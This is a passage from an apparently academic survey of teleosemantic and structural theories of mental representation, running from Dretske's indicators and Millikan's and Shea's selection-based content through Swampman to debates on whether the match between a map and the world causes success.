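P(F | S, in fixed background conditions) = 1

Lockery and Stich use a looser definition that requires only a strong correlation. On either definition, indication is very common. A wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year, and in a dry region it may also indicate that the year was rainy, but the ring is not a belief about rain. On the strict definition, an indicator also cannot be wrong, because S indicates F only if F holds.

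Dretske then considers how a system uses its indicators. The engineer connects the strip to the furnace switch because the strip's bend indicates the temperature. This gives the strip the function of indicating the temperature, and for Dretske, to represent a condition is to have the function of indicating it. Things can fail to perform their functions, so the strip can now misrepresent the temperature. If it warps with age and closes the circuit in a warm room, it represents the room as cold. Kubota (2024), in *ドレツキ意味論の擁護* ("A Defence of Dretske's Semantics"), attributes the idea's appeal to how simply it separates representation from correlation and allows for error.

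The engineer already has beliefs, so the thermostat cannot show how content arises. To show that, Dretske uses the example of a rat in a box with a light and a lever. Several states of the rat's brain correlate with the light, but at first none of them makes the rat press the lever. Then the rat happens to press it while the light is on and gets food, which it never gets by pressing in the dark. As the rat keeps pressing, a state C that indicates the light gradually comes to cause the pressing. Dretske says that learning has recruited C to control the pressing because of what C indicates, and that C has thereby gained the function of indicating the light. He now counts C as a simple belief, an internal map that guides the rat's behavior.

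Woodward's test supports the claim that indication matters here. Suppose a surgeon alters a second rat so that the same brain cells respond to a randomly timed tone instead of the light. If food still comes only for presses made in the light, these cells will not come to control lever pressing. The surgeon has changed only what C indicates, and the rat's brain ends up with different connections from the first rat's.

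### Objections to Dretske

Critics often object that the rat's training explains why its brain connects C to pressing, but not why its paw came down a moment ago. Dretske can answer that the training is among the causes of that movement too. As Ludwig notes, a structuring cause contributes to an effect by producing a condition that the trigger needs. An electrician who installed a doorbell last year is one of the causes of its ringing today. But this answer gives a causal role to what C indicated during training, not to whether C is accurate now. If a fault switches C on in the dark, the rat presses the lever just as it does in the light. Dretske does not rebut the exclusion argument for single movements, and applies his own account to a different effect, the wiring.

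Ludwig points out that neuroscientists could in principle explain the wiring too, so the exclusion argument may apply again. They could trace how each reward altered the rat's synapses. But their explanation would have to include the arrival of the food, which depended on whether the light was on. A rat that began with the same brain but got no food for pressing would have ended up with different connections. So a physical explanation of the wiring has to include things outside the rat, which an explanation of a single movement can leave out.

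Ludwig also doubts whether people who ask for someone's reasons want to hear about that person's past. If we were convinced that a man had come into existence five minutes ago, we would still explain what he did by his beliefs and desires. A more serious difficulty is that most human beliefs do not lead to any particular movement. A man who believes that someone has insulted him may do nothing, return the insult, hit the other man or start planning his downfall, depending on what else he believes and wants. Dretske could reply that learning recruits a belief for a whole role and not for one movement, but then rewarding a rat for pressing a lever is no longer a model of how this happens. Lockery and Stich conclude that the theory is a poor account of human thought but identifies a kind of representation that is useful in animal psychology. Their conclusion is reasonable because the theory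 works best where one state controls one response.

Ludwig's main objection concerns the order of events. C gains the function of indicating the light only when it has come to cause pressing because it indicated the light. So C had no content while training was connecting it to the lever, and its content cannot explain the connection. Let W be the fact that C causes a movement, and D the fact that C indicated the light. On Dretske's definition, for C to represent the light is for W to hold because of D. If C's content explained W, it would follow that

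W because (W because D)

But W holds because of D, and not because of the further fact that D explains W.

Dretske replied at a conference in 1991 that content points to the real cause, C's past indication. Similarly, a doctor who says that a patient's skin is red because it is sunburnt tells him something useful, even though the sun reddened his skin, not the fact that the redness counts as sunburn. Ludwig asks why we should not just mention the past indication. We could, as the doctor could just mention the sun, so Dretske's reply shows that explaining behaviour by content can be useful but does not make content a cause. He also cannot define content as past indication alone, because almost everything that has lasted for a while has indicated something and so would have content.

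Other critics have argued that the structuring causes are the particular occasions on which C and the relevant condition occurred together, rather than facts about meaning or information. In their view, Dretske would have to distinguish meanings much more finely than people ordinarily do, and even then the information that C carried would be a better candidate for the cause than its meaning. Suppose that a rat presses the lever 40 times while C is active, and that the light is on for 38 of those presses. In a second rat, C has no connection with the light, but by luck the two coincide just as often. The same rewards will then strengthen the same connections in both rats, so once the occasions are fixed, whether C indicates the light makes no further difference to the wiring.

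This makes it harder to say that meaning caused the wiring, but it does not show that indication is irrelevant. If the light is on half the time and nothing connects it to C, the chance that it is on for at least 38 of the 40 presses is (780 + 40 + 1)/2⁴⁰, which is less than one in a billion. In the ordinary rat, C and the light coincide so often because C indicates the light. So indication can cause the wiring through the occasions it produces, like the lighting of the fuse in Yablo's example.

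Another objection is that Dretske misdescribes the thermostat. The room's temperature causes changes in the strip, but the strip's curvature also corresponds systematically to the temperature, and the critic holds that this correspondence explains how the strip controls the furnace. A strip that heated up with the room but kept its shape would still be affected by the temperature, but it would never close the circuit. A strip whose curvature matched the temperature without any causal link between them would run the furnace just as well as a normal one.

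This is a good objection to theories on which content depends on what causes a state. It is weaker against Dretske's theory, because the engineer recruited the strip's bend, and the shape of a rigid strip indicates nothing about the temperature. On the looser definition, a correlation without a causal link would also count as indication. The orderly relation also explains why the thermostat has a dial. A device that always switches at 68 degrees needs only two states, but an owner who changes the setting to 60 or 72 relies on the strip bending a little further with each degree.

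### Millikan and Shea

Dretske thought that only learning could give content this explanatory role. In his view, natural selection may explain why frogs now have a certain kind of wiring, but not why any individual frog has it. Ruth Millikan's theory, set out in 1984, centres on natural selection. She also begins with the mechanism that uses a state, whereas Dretske begins with what the state indicates. When a honeybee returns to the hive and dances, other bees fly off in a direction that depends on the dance. In the past, flying there helped the colony when there was nectar at that place. For Millikan, the dance represents nectar as being there because the presence of nectar explains how earlier responses to such dances succeeded.

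On this theory, a representation does not have to be reliable. Natural selection could preserve an alarm that is right one time in ten if running away does little harm and staying can be fatal. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, thinks Millikan leaves too much out. If content depends only on what a response needs to succeed, attributing it does little more than sort states by their effects, and it gives us no reason to expect nectar when a bee dances. Shea therefore also requires that, during selection, the state had some useful relation to the condition it represents, such as a correlation.

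Shea also broadens the kinds of history that count. Larry Wright had proposed that a thing's function is whichever of its effects explains why the thing is there. But a small stone may stay in place on a river bed because it props up a larger stone that holds it down, and a leaking gas hose may go on leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to mend it. These effects are not functions of the kind that matter for representation. To exclude them, Shea accepts only three processes that stabilise behaviour:

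- natural selection, when an outcome helped ancestors to survive or reproduce;
- learning from feedback, as when a child claps, her parent smiles and she becomes more likely to clap again;
- persistence, when an outcome has helped to keep an individual organism alive, as when an *E. coli* bacterium changes direction at random on meeting more of a harmful chemical and so tends to end up somewhere safer.

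The system must also achieve the outcome robustly, in response to different inputs and in different conditions. (Deliberate design can take the place of these processes, as in the thermostat, but Shea sets it aside because designers already have thoughts.)

Some of these processes are more selective than others. A parent's smile strengthens clapping in particular, and natural selection favours animals with a disposition over animals without it. But a bacterium that survives keeps all its dispositions, including the useless ones. In Sober's terms, there is selection *of* everything about the bacterium, so its survival alone is weak evidence that anything was selected *for* its accuracy.

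### Can content cause the selection that produces it?

If a state gets its content from selection, it had no content beforehand, so its content cannot have been the reason for that selection. This generalizes Ludwig's point about the order of events, and it applies to Millikan and Shea as much as to Dretske. But it does not apply to later selection, which the content could still affect.

Shea describes a simple machine that shows how this could work. It moves along a line and has to recharge its battery from time to time. One register, r, goes along with the machine's position, and another, t, sets a target. The speed of the wheels depends on the difference

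δ = t − r

and the machine stops when this reaches zero. At first, t changes at random every so often. When the machine happens to stop at the charger, t locks at its current value, and from then on the machine returns to that spot.

Suppose that the charger is 10 metres along the line, so t locks at 10. Before the machine first recharged, nothing in its history made 10 a better target than 3, but now t represents the charger as being at 10 metres. If someone then moves the charger to 12 metres, the machine still rolls to 10 metres, with the same values in its registers. But t is now inaccurate, so the battery runs down and the machine soon stops moving. If nobody had moved the charger, the machine would have recharged and gone on returning to it. The vehicle and the movement are the same in both cases, but the machine keeps its disposition only in the case where t is accurate.

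A trained rat is similar. If a fault makes C keep coming on in the dark, the rat presses the lever and gets nothing, and the connection between C and pressing weakens. This explanation is not circular, because the events happen at different times. What t represents on Tuesday depends on Monday's recharging, and whether the machine is still running on Wednesday depends on whether t was accurate on Tuesday.

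The sceptic's reply about the ink and the bridge applies to the machine too, and Shea does not claim to refute it. He holds that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure, at least in the way that Jackson and Pettit's program explanations do, but he stays neutral on whether content is a cause. Two of his reasons for caution are that content depends partly on history and partly on the effects it is supposed to explain.

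### What the frog represents

Philosophers often illustrate that last difficulty with a frog. When a cell in its retina fires, the frog shoots out its tongue towards a particular place, where there is usually a fly. But the frog will also snap at a dark pellet on a wire. The firing might represent a fly, something nutritious or just a small dark thing, and we cannot tell when the frog is making a mistake until we know which it represents.

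| What is in front of the frog | If the content is "small dark thing" | If the content is "fly" | If the content is "flying food" | Does the frog get food? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate | Yes |
| A dark pellet on a moving wire | Accurate | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | No |
| A dark scrap of meat on a moving wire | Accurate | Inaccurate | Accurate | Yes |

Accuracy matches feeding in all three of these cases only if the content is "flying food". If we choose that content because it fits the frog's successes, it is no surprise that accurate frogs get fed. Explaining feeding by accuracy then starts to resemble saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a power to induce sleep. Shea's requirement of a correlation helps, because the cell's tendency to fire when food is nearby does not merely restate the frog's success.

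History does rule out some of the candidates. Fodor applied his argument about traits that always occur together to "fly" and "small dark thing", and Shea's answer is much like Sober's. Being small and dark does not nourish a frog, and the ancestors survived because what they caught was nutritious. Shea also rejects "something that promotes fitness", since this restates the result without explaining it. "Something worth eating" is too general, because frogs catch other prey in other ways, and different internal states correlate with that prey. But he finds nothing to decide between "fly" and "flying nutritious object", and he thinks we should expect some indeterminacy in such a simple system. There may therefore be no fact about whether a frog that snaps at the scrap of meat has made a mistake.

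A history of selection can also make a state represent something its owner cannot detect. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimus, which are attracted to the red of the sun and so climb hills at dusk. This keeps them away from their predators, the snorfs, which hunt only in the valleys. Pietroski thinks the kimus must represent redness, since they are not sensitive to snorfs. Shea replies that if kimus are simple enough, their state represents the direction that is free of snorfs. If he is right, the accuracy of this state affects which kimus survive, even though no signal from a snorf ever reaches a surviving kimu. This is possible because natural selection can work by killing the kimus that go the wrong way, whereas a rat's brain learns only from what happens to that rat.

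### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson described a case that is a problem for every theory of this kind. Lightning strikes a swamp, and by chance the molecules there form an exact duplicate of Davidson, called Swampman. Swampman walks and talks as Davidson does, but he has no history of learning or selection, so if content requires such a history, he has no beliefs. Many philosophers find this impossible to accept. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* adapts Shylock's speech from *The Merchant of Venice* to Swampman, asking whether he doesn't laugh when tickled. In *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, Ryder reports an informal survey of like-minded colleagues in which this problem was the most important reason for not adopting teleosemantics.

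David Papineau replies that teleosemantics resembles the discovery that water is H2O. It describes what content is in the actual world, where there are no swampmen, and does not have to fit every case we can imagine. Millikan replies that Swampman is not a member of the human species, because common descent unites a species, so we have no right to extend generalisations about people to him. Shea objects that if Swampman stepped off a cliff, he would fall just as people do. Millikan still has to show why generalisations about content, unlike those about falling, depend on ancestry.

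Shea's own defence is that without a history there may be nothing for content to explain. He imagines a system, formed by chance, that reliably catches moving objects, and another that reliably lets them glance off the edge of its hand. Nothing in the present structure of either system makes catching a success and missing a failure. If an accident turned the catcher into a misser, we could not say whether it had gone wrong or simply acquired a different disposition. If it had already learned from catching things, we could say that it had gone wrong. So Shea denies content to these systems only until they have interacted with their surroundings for a while. He also restricts the claim to simple systems and allows that a swamp human might have thoughts from the start.

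Demski argues in *Teleosemantics & Swampman* that a thing means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. The process might be evolution, a person's efforts or the algorithm that trains a language model. This explains why a map is about a valley and not the reverse, even though each matches the other, because the mapmaker adjusted the map to fit the valley. But "optimised" could mean that such a process really took place, or only that the thing has the kind of structure we would expect from one. Swampman's first thoughts mean nothing on the historical reading, while on the structural reading they have meaning at once, but so does a cloud of gas whose molecules happen to spell "1+1=2" for an instant. Demski leaves the choice open, and adds that even on the historical reading Swampman's brain would soon start to improve the fit between his thoughts and the world, which would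 give them meaning.

Swampman also raises a difficulty about causes. Suppose he is thirsty, turns on a tap and drinks. His brain will strengthen the habit exactly as Davidson's would have, although on the historical reading his state had no content and so could not have been accurate. Similarly, if one of Shea's machines came together by chance with t already locked at 10, and the charger was at 12 metres, it would run down as surely as the machine that had learned where the charger was. The fit between a state and its surroundings therefore affects what a system retains even when the state has no history that would make it a representation. On the structural reading, Swampman's state does have content, so the difficulty does not arise in this form. But anyone who adopts it has to explain, without appealing to history, why catching an object is a success and letting it glance off is a failure.

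## What makes an internal structure a map

In Shea's machine, the register that sets the target is accurate when one number matches one position. A road map can also be accurate about how places are arranged, since the layout of its dots can match the layout of the towns. Many philosophers think some brain states represent in the same way, and call these states structural representations. Part of the appeal is that whether two arrangements match doesn't depend on what anyone thinks about them. But such matches are so common that hardly any of them explain anything, and philosophers disagree about which ones make a brain state a map.

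### Structural correspondence

A hypothetical railway line has four stations, A, B, C and D, in that order. The ticket machine has a button for each station, and each button switches on a different internal state: 1 for A, 2 for B, 3 for C and 4 for D. Wires join some of these states. When a passenger presses the buttons for the start and end of her journey, a signal travels along the wires from one state to the other, and the machine charges £1 for each wire on the way.

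Shea defines structural correspondence for cases like this. Let V be a relation among vehicles and H a relation among things in the world. V corresponds to H if some function f maps the vehicles onto the things in such a way that, for every pair of vehicles,

V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

The double arrow means "if and only if". Here V means "is wired to", H means "is next to on the line", and f pairs each state with the station on its button. So two states must share a wire exactly when their stations are neighbours. The table shows whether this holds for a machine wired in the order 1–2–3–4, and for another wired 1–3–2–4 because its builder crossed two wires.

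| States | Stations | Neighbours on the line? | Wired together in 1–2–3–4? | Wired together in 1–3–2–4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A and B | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 and 3 | A and C | No | No | Yes |
| 1 and 4 | A and D | No | No | No |
| 2 and 3 | B and C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 and 4 | B and D | No | No | Yes |
| 3 and 4 | C and D | Yes | Yes | No |

The correctly wired machine matches the line in all six rows, and all its fares are right. The machine with crossed wires does not match it in four. It charges £2 from A to B, which are one stop apart, and gets only the fares for A to D and B to C right.

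The correct machine needs only three wires to work out six fares. On a line with 20 stations, 19 wires would be enough for all 190 fares. If the railway opened a fifth station beyond D, the machine could work out the four new fares with one more state and one more wire. Shea makes a similar point about brains, where a new cell could come to represent a place just through its links to other cells, much as an unlabelled dot on a map stands for a particular town because of where it lies among the labelled ones.

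### Why correspondence is cheap

The machine with crossed wires also corresponds perfectly to the line, but under a different pairing of states with stations. If we pair state 3 with B and state 2 with C, the chain 1–3–2–4 matches the stations in order. We can tell from the buttons that this pairing is wrong, but not from the wiring. We could wire four states into a single chain in 12 ways, and every one of them matches the line under some pairing. Even the correct machine matches it under two pairings, because we could also read the chain backwards, with 1 for D and 4 for A.

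One structure can also match many things in the world. The chain of four states fits every railway line with four stations, and a street plan showing a square with one road leaving each corner fits every town with that layout. The correspondence alone cannot determine which town the plan represents.

Two things can share a structure without anyone wiring or drawing anything. The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the physical world. He argued that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing, because any collection with the right number of members can be given any structure. For example, if we pair each of four pebbles with a different station at random, and call two pebbles "partners" when their stations are neighbours, then without moving any pebbles we have made partnership among them correspond to adjacency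 among the stations.

As Shea says, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded in this way to the towns and rivers of India before the British mapped the country. Yet the Survey of India took years of work. The surveyors produced a sheet of paper on which distances matched those on the ground, and people can see and measure distances on paper.

Accepting only natural relations, such as distance, and excluding contrived ones like partnership is not enough to solve the problem, as Shea (2013) shows in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*. He supposes that honeybees signal distance by the number of waggles in a dance, with one waggle for nectar at 300 metres, two for 150 and three for 100. More waggles always mean a shorter flight, which is a natural correspondence. But the bees do not use this correspondence, because a follower responds to one dance at a time and never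 compares two. A scrambled code without that order, with one waggle for 75 metres, two for 300 and three for 60, would serve them equally well if dancers and followers both kept to it.

### Exploited correspondence

In his 2018 book, Shea replaces naturalness with conditions that depend on the system itself. One condition is that the system's processing must be sensitive to the relation among the vehicles. Suppose the builder of the ticket machine had also painted its four states in progressively darker shades of blue, from 1 to 4. The shades would correspond to the order of the stations, but nothing in the machine would respond to them. Shea's own example is the colour of neurons. Even if the relative hues of a rat's brain cells happened to match the layout of a maze, they could not help the rat find its way, because its brain responds to the cells' firing, not their hue.

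Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we can define a relation among the calls that corresponds to "higher than". But a monkey that hears the eagle call does not compare it with the other two. It relies on the correlation between that call and eagles, so the calls are indicators.

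The relation between vehicles must also exist independently of how the system reacts to them. A ticket machine with no wires could just store a list of six fares. Someone could say that states 1 and 2 are related because the machine charges £1 for that pair, and that this relation corresponds to adjacency. Shea does not count such relations, because otherwise any list of correct responses would be a map. He makes this objection to the psychologist Randy Gallistel, whose broader definition allows correspondences that exist only through an interpretive code.

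The other requirement is that success must depend on how close the match is. As a rough test, Shea suggests asking how the chance of success would change if the correspondence became closer or looser. The correspondence whose closeness has the largest effect is the best candidate for what the system represents. The wired ticket machine passes this test, since crossing two wires makes four of its six fares wrong. The match need not be perfect, because a map with one dot slightly out of place is still useful. Sometimes several slightly different correspondences tie, and Shea accepts that the content is then indeterminate to the same degree.

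A toy car invented by the philosopher Robert Cummins shows that the same structure can be a map in one system and not in another. The car contains a card with a winding slit, and a pin in the slit steers the front wheels. As the car rolls forward, its rear axle pulls the card past the pin, so the car turns right where the slit bends right. On a track whose bends match the slit, the car gets round without touching the sides. It has no sensors for the track, so its steering depends on how the positions along the card relate to one another. Shea says that if the car instead constantly detected where it was and moved the pin to the matching position on the card, it would no longer be exploiting the correspondence, although the card would have the same shape.

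Researchers can therefore find a correspondence in a brain without showing that the brain uses it. Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, discuss a popular method called representational similarity analysis. Experimenters show someone a series of pictures, record a pattern of brain activity for each, and calculate how much every two patterns differ:

difference = 1 − correlation between the two patterns

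If the patterns for a banana and an armadillo have a correlation of 0.2, their difference is 0.8. The full set of differences shows which objects produce similar patterns in the brain. In both humans and macaques, patterns for animate things resemble one another more than they resemble patterns for inanimate things. But the experimenters make these comparisons, and Mamak and Miłkowski accept that the method does not show whether later processing in the brain also makes them.

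Shea cites some evidence that it does. In one study, peculiarities in a person's brain patterns predicted peculiarities in that person's judgements about which objects were alike. In another, Constantinescu and colleagues (2016) taught people to transform one bird silhouette into another by changing the lengths of its neck and legs. Distances between patterns of brain activity corresponded to differences in the two lengths together. Shea expects that a closer match to leg length alone would help people less at this task, and that a closer match to the overall size of the picture would hardly help. This prediction is reasonable, but confirming it would require altering the brain patterns and seeing whether performance changed.

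These requirements rule out Newman's pebbles, because partnership among pebbles has no effect on anything. But they also bring back a problem that appealing to structure seemed to avoid, since we can test whether a match affects success only if we know what counts as success. For the ticket machine, the railway company decides which fares are right. For animals, Shea again relies on history, so a newly formed Swampman would not yet be exploiting any of the correspondences in his brain.

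### Whether indicators are maps too

Many supporters of structural representation want it to be clearly different from indication, which they think is too common to count as real representation. Critics reply that indicators also meet the conditions for structural representation. Morgan (2013) argued this in *Representations gone mental*, and Nirshberg and Shapiro (2021) concluded that the two differ only in degree. In *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, Facchin lists his own earlier work on the critics' side.

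Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives the example of a cricket that has to avoid bats. Suppose a cell in its ear switches on when it receives a bat's ultrasound and is otherwise off. In his illustrative figures, the cell fires 50 times faster when on than when off, and ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of background noise. The relation "fires 50 times faster than" therefore corresponds to the relation "has 20,000 times the frequency of". The cricket escapes because the cell's state tracks whether there is ultrasound, so it seems to be exploiting a structural correspondence. If exploiting such a correspondence is enough to make a structure a map, then a thermostat also has a map of the temperature.

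Artiga thinks the two sides mean different things by "exploit". He imagines injecting the cricket with a substance that makes the cell fire 100 times faster when it is on than when it is off, instead of 50 times faster. The cell still switches on and off at the right times, so the cricket escapes as often as before, even though the relation between the two states has changed. The cricket therefore uses each state but not the relation between them. A light-sensitive cell in the eye is similar, even though it has many levels of activity. We could shuffle which level goes with which brightness, and the cell would work equally well as long as each brightness still had its own level and led to the same response.

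The same reasoning casts doubt on a favourite example of structural representation. Maley's *Structural and Analog Representation* illustrates the idea with the primary visual cortex, where neighbouring neurons represent neighbouring parts of the visual field. Artiga notes that this map-like layout may exist only because short connections use less energy. If so, a surgeon could move a neuron while keeping all its connections, and the animal would see as well as before.

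The cricket's cell also differs from a map in that it is never on and off at once, whereas all the dots on a map are there together. In *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, Shea calls a set of alternative signals "organized" when similar signals systematically stand for similar things. Paul Revere's signal for the arrival of the British army, one lantern if by land and two if by sea, was not organized, but it would have been if he had used a brighter lantern for a larger army. Organization is useful. For example, if the firing rates of two neurons represent numbers of objects, a third neuron can add the rates and so represent the total. But unlike the distance between two dots on a map, the relation between the two rates does not itself represent anything.

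Facchin also thinks people use "structural representation" for several things. Some mean a single vehicle with parts, like a map of Europe. Others mean a process whose successive states mirror successive states of the world, such as a program that subtracts sales from a shop's stock. An argument about one may not apply to the other.

Artiga then develops five definitions, each stricter than the last. All five require a structural correspondence that helps to explain success. The table lists what each definition adds, an example that meets it, and an example that the new condition excludes.

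| Added condition | Meets it | No longer qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses the states | The cricket's ultrasound cell | – |
| It also uses relations among the states | A bee's learned link between a colour and nectar | The cricket's cell |
| Some component is sensitive to those relations | Synchronised firing for features of the same object | The bee's learned link |
| It performs different mathematical operations on the states (richness) | Finding food by comparing the view with a remembered one | Synchronised firing |
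| It can work offline, without current input | A rat's map of its surroundings | Comparing the view with a remembered one |

The bee's learned link between color and nectar is a difficult case for anyone who wants a sharp boundary between maps and other structures. Artiga imagines a child who paints all the flowers in a garden pink, so the local bees learn to associate pink with nectar. Bees near a field of sunflowers learn to associate yellow with nectar. When the paint is gone, only the bees near the sunflowers still have a reliable guide to food, because their link matches a lasting connection in the world. The match between relations therefore affects success, even though the mechanism may be just two connected indicators. The mechanism fails the stricter definitions of a map because no other part of the bee's brain responds to the strength of the link.

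Synchronised firing does meet that condition, if a well-known hypothesis is correct. The brain processes colour and shape in different areas, so someone who sees a yellow circle and a green square has to keep track of which colour goes with which shape. According to the hypothesis, neurons for "yellow" and "circle" fire in step, and other neurons detect that they do. In an experiment on a macaque, two neurons fired in step when a single bar crossed the areas they respond to, but not when two separate bars did. Artiga does not count this relation as rich, because it only ever represents that two features belong to the same object. An animal that remembers how a landmark looked from a feeding place does more, because it calculates how its present view differs from the remembered one and moves to reduce the difference.

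Artiga doubts that any of the five definitions gives supporters what they want. The looser ones let in indicators or simple associations. With the stricter ones, he suspects that sensitivity, richness or offline use makes something a clear case of representation, rather than the correspondence. These features also do not reliably occur together. For example, a body clock can keep time for days without daylight, so a simple indicator of the time of day can work offline.

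Artiga's own injection test shows that the cricket uses only the match between states and conditions, whereas the rat also uses a match between relations. This weakens his inference that if both animals use a correspondence, the correspondence cannot be what makes the rat's map special. His doubts about which features occur together are harder to answer, but they concern what deserves to be called a representation. He accepts that correspondences help to explain success.

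Shea has another reason for thinking that maps are not just complicated indicators. A map can be accurate by luck, whereas an indicator has to correlate reliably with what it indicates. Groups of neurons sometimes fall spontaneously into repeating cycles. If a ten-stage cycle happened to match the ten main stages of a plant's life, an animal could use the short intervals between the neural stages to work out the long intervals between the plant's. The cycle would carry no information about plants, because it would have been the same whatever plants were like. The example is hypothetical, but it shows that a system could exploit a correspondence between an internal structure and the world without exploiting a correlation between them.

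### Checking one correspondence against another

Most of these accounts consider one correspondence at a time. Mamak and Miłkowski point out that the same brain activity may take part in several. One pathway might sort a pattern in the visual cortex by the shape it corresponds to, and another might sort the same pattern by motion. Mamak and Miłkowski argue that a system can then compare the results and detect some of its own errors.

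They start from a definition by Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman, who studied how information flows between systems that sort particular items into types. Suppose a scanner reads a typed page. One system consists of the marks on the page, sorted by shape, and the other consists of the stored characters, sorted by letter. One function, f^, takes each type of shape to a letter, and another, fᵥ, takes each stored character b back to the mark it came from. The two systems match if, for every character b and every shape a,

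fᵥ(b) has shape a ↔ b is stored as the letter f^(a)

In other words, the scanner stores a character as an R exactly when the mark on the page was R-shaped. Real brains are less precise, so Mamak and Miłkowski relax the condition and require it to hold only for some items and some types. Taken literally, this would allow a scanner that misread nearly every letter, and correspondence would again be too easy to achieve. They agree that resemblance is not enough, so they also require the system to use the correspondence to guide action and to be able to detect errors.

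An ordinary walker's map shows how such a check could work. Its contour lines correspond to the height of the land, and its blue lines to the course of the rivers. If a blue line climbs over a ridge, the walker can tell before she leaves home that the map is wrong, but not whether the river or the ridge is misplaced. Agreement is also informative if the sources are independent. If two independent sources answer the same yes-or-no question and each is wrong one time in ten, they will agree 82 times in 100 and be right in 81 of those cases. If both copied the same faulty survey, their agreement would add no evidence.

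Mamak and Miłkowski hold that a system can represent something only if it can detect errors. On their view, the frog that snaps at pellets may represent nothing, since frogs do not seem to notice any inconsistency between what they see and what they then feel on their tongues. The ticket machine would not qualify either, because it cannot detect that its wires are crossed. This view is stricter than Shea's theory but in one respect more lenient than Artiga's strictest definition, since it does not require offline use.

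They describe such checks as giving a system "proxy access" to whether its representations are true. The access is by proxy because the walker notices a clash between two parts of the map, which is a physical feature of the map itself. If a flood carries away a bridge overnight, the parts of her map still agree with one another, and checking them at home won't reveal the change. So a system can be sensitive to inconsistency, and through it to many inaccuracies, while its physical state and inputs still settle what it does.

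Mamak and Miłkowski also answer Matej Kohar, who argues that a vehicle's own structure can explain success without its similarity to the world. They reply that similarity is a relation between two things and cannot depend on only one of them. The ticket machine example supports their reply. If the stations had been in the order A, C, B, D, the machine wired 1–2–3–4 would have charged four wrong fares, and the one with crossed wires would have charged the right ones. So the wiring alone does not explain why the fares are right. But Kohar could still give the sceptic's reply about the ink and the bridge, since the wiring and the order of the stations together determine the fares.

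## Whether the match between a map and the world causes success

Philosophers disagree about whether the fit between the ticket machine's wiring and the railway line is a cause of the right fares, or whether "fit" is only a short way of mentioning the wiring and the line together. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) argue in *Structural representations* that the fit is a cause. They call it structural similarity, meaning the structural correspondence between a vehicle and what it represents. They think that explanations of a rat's success by its accurate inner map can be literally true. On some rival views, such explanations only add a helpful gloss to a description of the rat's brain, or are a convenient fiction.

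### Degrees of match and degrees of success

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski apply Woodward's test for causal relevance. X is how closely the vehicle's structure matches that of its target, the thing it represents. Y is how well the system performs the task that the vehicle serves, by any respectable measure, such as how often a rat finds food. Both come in degrees, from X₁ to Xₙ and Y₁ to Yₙ. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski claim that interventions that raise X also raise Y, and that interventions that lower X lower Y.

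They take their idea of success from the theory of mechanisms. A heart both makes a noise and pumps blood, but its function is pumping because that is how it contributes to circulation. Similarly, the function of a map in a rat's brain is its contribution to the rat's ability to find its way. Unlike Shea's theory, this account does not rely on a history of selection or learning, so it could apply to Swampman from the start. But it then needs some other reason to say that the map is for finding food rather than missing it.

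Suppose that a rat runs through a maze in the dark. It passes four junctions on its way to the food, and each wrong turn leads to a dead end that costs it 20 seconds. With a correct map it needs 30 seconds. With a map that is wrong at *k* of the four junctions, it needs

30 + 20*k* seconds

If an experimenter reversed the map at one junction, the time would rise to 50 seconds, and with two junctions reversed it would rise to 70. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine a similar experiment, in which someone distorts a rat's map of a maze it has already learned. They predict that the rat's performance would fall in proportion to the distortion.

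The prediction needs some care, because some errors in a map slow the rat more than others. If the maze has a fifth junction in a wing that the rat never enters, reversing the map there doesn't slow the rat at all. Two maps with one error each can therefore produce times that differ by 20 seconds. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski deal with this case by saying that the map has to resemble the relevant part of the environment. But then X measures how well a map fits a place for a particular task, not how much the two resemble each other overall.

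They also think that a closer match helps only up to a point. One reason is cost, since a more detailed vehicle takes more time and computation to build and use. Another is overfitting, which happens when a model matches accidental features of past experience and so predicts the future less well. For example, suppose that food is behind the left door on 70% of days, at random, and behind the right door on the rest. One animal remembers exactly where the food was on each of the last ten days and repeats that sequence over the next ten. Another always goes left. If the last ten days included seven with food on the left, the animal with the detailed record can expect to be right on

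0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of the next ten days, while the other animal can expect to be right on 70%. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski conclude that the match is causally relevant to success only within a certain range, and that increasing it further may even do harm.

Neither reason shows that the match itself ever does harm. The detailed record matches the last ten days better but is a worse guide to the days on which the animal will use it. The size of an enormous map slows a walker down, and would do so just as much if the map were wrong. In Woodward's terms, the size affects her success by a route that bypasses the match. An experimenter who held factors such as size constant might find that a closer match to the relevant target never reduced success.

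### Two maps and two mazes

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that crediting a rat's success to the structure of its map, and leaving out the match between the map and the maze, confuses what the rat does with whether it succeeds. They are answering the objection that the match can be left out because nobody can change it without changing the map or the maze. A T-shaped maze illustrates the difference between what the rat does and whether it succeeds. There is food at the end of one arm, and the rat cannot see or smell it until it gets there.

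| | Food in the left arm | Food in the right arm |
|---|---|---|
| Map shows food on the left | Goes left, finds food | Goes left, finds nothing |
| Map shows food on the right | Goes right, finds nothing | Goes right, finds food |

As with the traveller's maps of the two valleys, the map alone fixes the route but not whether the rat succeeds. If the two mazes are equally common, and which map the rat has is unrelated to which maze it is in, then

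P(food | left map) = P(food | right map) = 1/2

P(food | map matches maze) = 1

P(food | map does not match maze) = 0

Woodward expects a useful causal relationship to be systematic, so that we can say which values of the cause go with which values of the effect, and stable, so that it holds in many different circumstances. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the relationship between the map's structure and success is neither systematic nor stable. Replacing a left map with a right map gains the rat a meal in one maze and loses it a meal in the other. The relationship between success and the map's match with the world is both systematic and stable.

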